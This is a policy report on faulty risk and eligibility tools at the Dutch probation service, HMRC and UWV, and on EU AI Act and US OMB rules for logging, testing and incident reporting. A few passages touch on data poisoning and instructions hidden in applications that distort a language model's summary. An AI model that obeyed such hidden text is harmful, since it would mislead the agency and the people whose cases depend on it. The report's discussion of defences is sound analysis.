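The Dutch probation service kept using OxRec for about seven months after the inspectors' first warning, which amounts to roughly 25,000 more assessments at a rate of 43,500 a year. State Secretary Van Bruggen defended the delay in written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). He argued that a pause affects the daily work of many officers, though it may look like a small change, and that the service first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice. The service had not thought it could responsibly pause before 12 February.

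The officers fall back on their own structured judgement. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, they still complete a questionnaire on nine subjects, including housing, finances and addiction. They now check their conclusion by, for example, having a colleague review it instead of comparing it with OxRec. The service agreed these arrangements with prosecutors, courts and the prison service.

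Van Bruggen's explanation is only partly convincing. Finding a second reader for some 3,600 assessments a month takes planning, and the inspectors did not deliver their final report until December 2025. But officers already filled in the questionnaire before they turned to OxRec, so most of the fallback existed. Neither the answers to parliament nor the ministry's earlier letter mentions a warning to judges in the meantime. Such a warning would not have required a new way of working.

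The service also repaired the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025, while OxRec was still in use. Officers had therefore relied on the tool through the summer with its largest fault uncorrected, and they stopped using it only after the repair. By then the inspectors had raised other objections, including outdated data and possible discrimination through the questions about neighbourhood and income.

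The service plans to verify the whole OxRec program before using it again, and the inspectors want it to repeat this after every change. The initial check should show whether the repair applied the wrong formula to short-term prisoners, which would have happened if the six-month rule was left unchanged. The ministry expected to report to parliament on progress in autumn 2026.

Both the ministry and Van Bruggen said that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the advice officers gave, let alone whether judges would have decided differently. They reasoned that every piece of advice rests on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

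That is a good reason not to publish a figure for how many sentences were wrong, but a weaker reason not to recalculate the scores. According to the service's entry in the Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, officers enter the thirteen answers in a digital system and the results appear in an appendix to each advisory report. If the service has kept those records, it could list everyone whose risk category was wrong. Officers could then reassess the people still in detention or under supervision, for whom it could make a difference, without having to reconstruct what a colleague was thinking in 2021.

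### HMRC's repairs and second rollout

HMRC stopped opening child benefit enquiries about two weeks after it recognised the problem, and the delay harmed eligible families. If eligible families made up the same share of enquiries as in the whole rollout, about 3,100 of the 5,240 enquiries from the week of 20 October alone involved them.

The stop did protect other claimants. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office had returned 40,537 matches. HMRC had removed 2,077 of these and opened enquiries into 23,794, suspending payments immediately. Most of the remaining 14,666 claimants kept their payments while HMRC deferred their cases to a later rollout.

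HMRC could easily find the affected families because it had a list of everyone whose payments it had suspended. It trained temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check it had earlier thought too difficult for them, and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. The simpler check was less thorough than the pilot's and favoured the claimant, which seems right when an agency is correcting its own mistake. HMRC gave other families four more weeks to reply. It had closed 76% of the eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 of these families waiting into the new year.

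HMRC apologised and backdated the payments to eligible families. It also offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC pointed to this low total when the auditors asked about claimants' experience, but the total is a poor measure of harm because compensation depended mainly on whether someone complained. HMRC could not calculate the average time families had waited for their money.

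The second rollout began in March 2026, with staff again checking payroll records before opening an enquiry, as they had in the pilot. The pilot had the same gap in its travel data, so HMRC also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. It excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland and children born after the supposed absence. The first form now has 15 questions, down from as many as 73. Families keep their benefit for at least a month while they reply. If they do not reply, HMRC suspends it and gives them another month before making a decision.

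At first HMRC opened no more than 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked every case. The limit rose to 100 in the second half of April. In his September letter to parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive reported almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July (Marks, 2026). At those limits there would have been fewer than 2,000, so HMRC must have sped up considerably. It has since made the exercise part of its normal work.

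Of the roughly 650 cases that HMRC had closed, almost half were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout, but the total behind that 39% includes the families cleared by the late payroll check. Without them, the first rollout's figure was also about 50%. The other changes have therefore not yet visibly improved the selection, although 650 cases are too few to be sure. Their clearest benefit is that an eligible family selected by mistake has to fill in a form but no longer loses its income first.

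HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it estimated in 2024. To make up some of the difference, it is considering whether to look further back for absences. An unplanned extension of the look-back period contributed to the errors in the first rollout. Marks promises a safeguard against enquiries into absences that ended before the family's claim began.

### Whom does a risk selection miss?

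UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, had a much harder time finding its errors. It had miscalculated an estimated 32,770 of about 252,000 disability benefits. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported that UWV did not have enough staff to check every benefit for every error, so UWV used a risk analysis to choose 43,000 benefits and checked only the daily wage in those.

Selecting the right files for review saves a lot of work. Suppose the 43,000 selected files contained 80% of the wrong benefits, or about 26,200. Staff would find an error in about three of every five files. The other 209,000 files would contain about 6,550 errors, so staff would have to read about 32 files to find each one. If staff skipped those files, about 6,550 people would keep receiving the wrong amount and would have no reason to suspect it.

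UWV's first selection turned out to be too narrow. Dagblad010's *UWV breidt onderzoek naar mogelijke fouten WIA-uitkeringen uit* (2026) reports that employees doing the first checks warned that it might miss benefits that could be wrong. In September 2026, UWV widened the selection to 73,000 (UWV, 2026). It had already established that about 21,000 of these were correct, which left 52,000 to check by hand. UWV had earlier told about 13,000 of the people now due for a check that they did not need one. It apologised and planned to write to them in October.

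Agencies should therefore carefully word the letters they send after a selection. "We found no reason to check your benefit" is accurate, but many people will read it as "your benefit is correct".

Selection criteria usually come from errors that staff already understand, so they tend to miss unusual ones, such as two digits swapped while retyping a figure. A check of the daily wage also cannot find a mistake in the medical assessment. A review of existing benefits will not find people who were wrongly refused one, and the Court of Audit estimated that UWV had done this to 400 people.

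Checking a small random sample of unselected files can show whether the selection is too narrow. If 3% of the unselected benefits were wrong, as in the example, a sample of 100 files would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The agency could also let anyone outside the selection ask for a check, although this mostly helps people who understand how their benefit works.

A large back payment in one year could raise someone's taxable income and reduce their rent or health-care allowance. UWV's compensation therefore does not count as income, and recipients owe no tax on it. People who received too much do not have to repay anything, unlike the West Virginia household in the food-aid case. Waiving repayment costs public money, but it gives people less reason to fear having their case checked.

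### Stopping or continuing

The main argument for keeping a faulty tool in use is that working without it may be worse. In the Algorithm Register, the probation service cites research showing that an instrument combined with professional judgement does better than judgement based on experience alone. If that holds for OxRec, thousands of assessments are slightly less accurate each month the tool is out of use.

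But that research presumably concerns instruments that calculate correctly. Nobody seems to have tested whether officers with the faulty OxRec did better than officers without it. The faulty tool may still have had some value, because swapping the formulas does not change how never-detained people rank against each other. But it ranked drug users too low for general reoffending, and people with severe mental illness too low because it had no question about such illness. A judge also sees one person's percentage and risk category, which could be wrong.

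Correction also depends on whether the agency can undo the decision. Welingelichte Kringen's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering* quotes a Dutch victim-support organisation's warning that a score that is too low can lead to earlier leave or lighter supervision. A spokesperson for the judiciary replied that judges weigh all the facts and never rely on the advice alone. Still, a memo to the state secretary, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), acknowledges that the advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. If a score that is too high contributes to a suspect's detention, later compensation cannot restore the time spent in custody.

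The choice is easier to weigh for child benefit because both mistakes involve the same amount, about £117 a month for one child (£27.05 a week). If HMRC keeps paying during an enquiry, it loses that amount each month for every ineligible one-child family, though it can try to recover the money. If it suspends payment, every eligible one-child family goes without the same amount each month until HMRC restores it. When about half of the families are ineligible, the totals are roughly equal, but HMRC can wait for its money much more easily than a parent with rent to pay. The case for paying during checks is even stronger at UWV, where people live on their benefit and stopping it would have hurt them far more than the errors did.

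The probation service may have had another option in the summer of 2025. The software had OxRec's formulas the wrong way round, but the correct ones were public. While programmers repaired the software, officers could have used a spreadsheet to calculate the right percentage from the same thirteen answers. They would have had to copy each result into the report by hand, which could have introduced typing errors, and the inspectors' objections to the tool itself would have remained.

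## What must agencies log, test and report by law?

The Dutch probation service kept using OxRec for about seven months after inspectors first warned it of faults. The European Union's AI Act will require public bodies to suspend a high-risk AI system in such a situation, but that duty does not apply yet, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers OxRec. In the United States, a White House memorandum already requires federal agencies to test and monitor some of their AI.

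### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding who receives public benefits and predicting who will reoffend. The Act divides the duties between the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed, and the "deployer", which uses it. An agency that builds its own system is both. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording since July 2026.

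A high-risk system must record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the probation service had kept only six months of logs, they would have covered about a fourteenth of the seven years in which OxRec was wrong. The Act specifies exactly what a log must contain only for certain biometric systems, so another system's log could meet the minimum and still lack the inputs needed to recalculate a score. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years, and it should at least show how the system was meant to work.

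The provider must have written procedures for managing changes and for testing the system before, during and after development, but the Act lets the provider choose the tests. The system must be suitably accurate, as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and able to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its outputs. Where appropriate, its protections must include measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Such inputs presumably include instructions hidden in an application. Nobody has a reliable defence against hidden instructions, so regulators will have to decide how much protection is enough.

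The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. That rule gives little protection to a tenant with one false record, because the dataset as a whole can still be representative. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, separately requires personal data to be accurate.

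If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the supervisory authority without undue delay and suspend use. The rule contains no exception for an agency that needs time to arrange a fallback. If this rule had applied in July 2025, the probation service would have found it hard to justify waiting until February.

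Agencies that build on a supplier's language model depend on that supplier to warn them of faults. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. An agency could use that agreement to require notice of faults such as Anthropic's misrouted requests, with enough detail to identify which of its summaries to redo.

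### When is a wrong output a serious incident?

A wrong score is not by itself a "serious incident" under the Act. The malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

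A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The provider must normally report it within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities.

For a benefits office, the third item matters most. A fault that stopped payments mainly to one ethnic group would probably qualify, but one that underpaid 1,000 people by €10 a month might not, even if it lasted for years.

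### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

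| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system from 2 December 2027 | From its first use |
| Older system, private user | Only after a substantial modification |
| Older system, public authority | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a substantial modification |

The longer period could discourage improvements. An agency that retrains an old model in 2028 may have to comply at once, while one that leaves it unchanged has until August 2030. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's purpose. Correcting a mistyped parameter should therefore not count, but retraining might. The inspectors want the probation service to retrain OxRec, and it could avoid having to comply early by finishing before December 2027.

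### Is OxRec an AI system?

All of this applies to OxRec only if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires, among other things, that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The probation service's objection that OxRec does not keep learning while in use is weak, because under the definition a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to.

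The inspectors set out their case in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. Researchers estimated OxRec's parameters from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, each labelled with whether and when the person reoffended. The inspectors call this supervised machine learning, and therefore inference. The software also has some autonomy, because it calculates the prediction without further human involvement once an officer has entered the thirteen answers.

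The Act bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling people. The inspectors add that OxRec resembles one at first sight but is not banned, because an officer makes the final assessment. They therefore consider it a high-risk system that must meet most of the requirements from August 2030.

In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), published in the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) find this reasoning persuasive at first glance but see two reasons for caution. The European Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that this exclusion applies to OxRec, because no rule of thumb could reproduce the way it combines many characteristics.

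Their more serious reservation is about the method, Cox regression, which was developed in the 1970s to estimate patients' chances of survival. Researchers using it decide in advance which characteristics to include and how they relate to each other, and the calculation only estimates their weights. A neural network can learn from the data that, for example, young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. OxRec is not AI if "infers" requires something like that.

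Bijlsma and colleagues also explain why complexity is a poor way to separate statistics from machine learning. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, likewise only estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists call it machine learning. Methodologists more often distinguish the fields by purpose, with statistics explaining relationships and machine learning predicting new cases, as OxRec does.

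They are not convinced by the inspectors' exclusion of STATIC-99R and two similar questionnaires either. The Act's exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for software that merely carries out instructions, such as a database filter, and these questionnaires also rest on statistical research. (A questionnaire that an officer fills in on paper would fall outside the Act anyway, because no machine is involved.)

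A broad reading of the Act's definition could cover everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could leave out a score that affects whether someone goes to prison. Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between the two readings. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the decision lies with the EU's Court of Justice. The inspectors' reading seems closer to the wording of the Act, which lists predictions as a typical output.

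### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision.

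| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test before deployment; if it cannot see the code or model, query the service and study the answers, or have the vendor run the agency's test data |
| Impact assessment | Assess data quality and likely effects, with a reviewer who did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring | Look for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its data or its use |
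| Human oversight | Train operators, make people accountable and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

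The memorandum binds agencies but gives the public no rights, so a claimant could not sue over a missed test. It exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices. It does not cover national security systems or state and local governments, which leaves out Michigan's unemployment agency and Allegheny County.

Compliance by the deadline was uneven, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The news site contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their published AI inventories. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had stopped using four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures and independent review as incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had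 neither published an update nor replied.

The Department of Energy removed the obligation for both of its deployed high-impact uses by reclassifying them as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The new classifications may be correct, since an assistant for office documents is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. FedScoop found hardly any waivers, perhaps because an agency that reclassifies a system does not need one.

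The survey relied on what agencies reported and did not check whether, for instance, an agency that had completed the monitoring field had anyone watching the system.

### When guidance becomes binding

Much of the detailed technical advice is voluntary. The best-known American example, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends testing and monitoring but carries no penalty for those who ignore it. The AI framework from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is also voluntary.

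Guidance can become an obligation when a body with authority over agencies adopts it. *Fraud and Improper Payments*, testimony to Congress by GAO's chief scientist, Thomas, gives the example of GAO's separate framework for managing fraud risks. An OMB circular has required agencies to follow that framework's leading practices since 2016. Some of NIST's security standards are also mandatory for federal systems, although its AI framework is not.

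Companies need not use European technical standards, but the European Union's amending regulation refers to "harmonised" standards that create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. An agency that departs from such a standard must show in some other way that it meets the law.

### Data breaches and wrong outputs

The duty to report a data breach is older and clearer than the duty to report a wrong score. Under the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, an organisation must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A breach of security counts if it leads to personal data being exposed, destroyed, lost or altered.

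American state breach-notification laws mostly apply when someone obtains personal data without permission. Federal agencies have a broader duty to report security incidents, which include threats to a system's integrity made "without lawful authority". They would have to report an intruder who changed a threshold, even if the intruder read no files, but not an authorised update that contained a mistake. The practices in Vought's memorandum do not include reporting individual malfunctions to an outside body.

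The next table applies the European rules to the invented housing agency, assuming that the AI Act's duties are in force and that the agency's software counts as AI.

| Event | Data-breach notice | Serious-incident report |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies tenants' files | Yes, unless a risk to them is unlikely | Probably not |
| An intruder changes a tenant's wage | Yes, unless a risk to her is unlikely | Only if a listed harm follows |
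| An intruder lowers the threshold | Unclear, because a threshold is not personal data | Only if a listed harm follows |
| An authorised update drops the pay period | Unclear, because a faulty update may not be a breach of security | Only if a listed harm follows |
| A programmer swaps two formulas before launch | No | Only if a listed harm follows |
| Hidden text in an application distorts a summary | Probably not | Only if a listed harm follows |
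| A fault pays tenants slightly too much | No | Probably not |

The software may well not count as AI. People wrote the housing formula, so it falls outside the AI Act as the inspectors read it. The American memorandum excludes systems whose behaviour follows only "human-defined rules". If a coding error in such a formula put honest tenants under investigation, the agency might not have to report it under either the Act or the memorandum.

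Even when the AI Act applies, its incident reports go to providers and authorities. The agency must tell a tenant that a high-risk system is helping to decide her case, but the Act does not require it to tell her later that her score was wrong. She could appeal or ask for a correction under data-protection law, but only if she already suspected an error.
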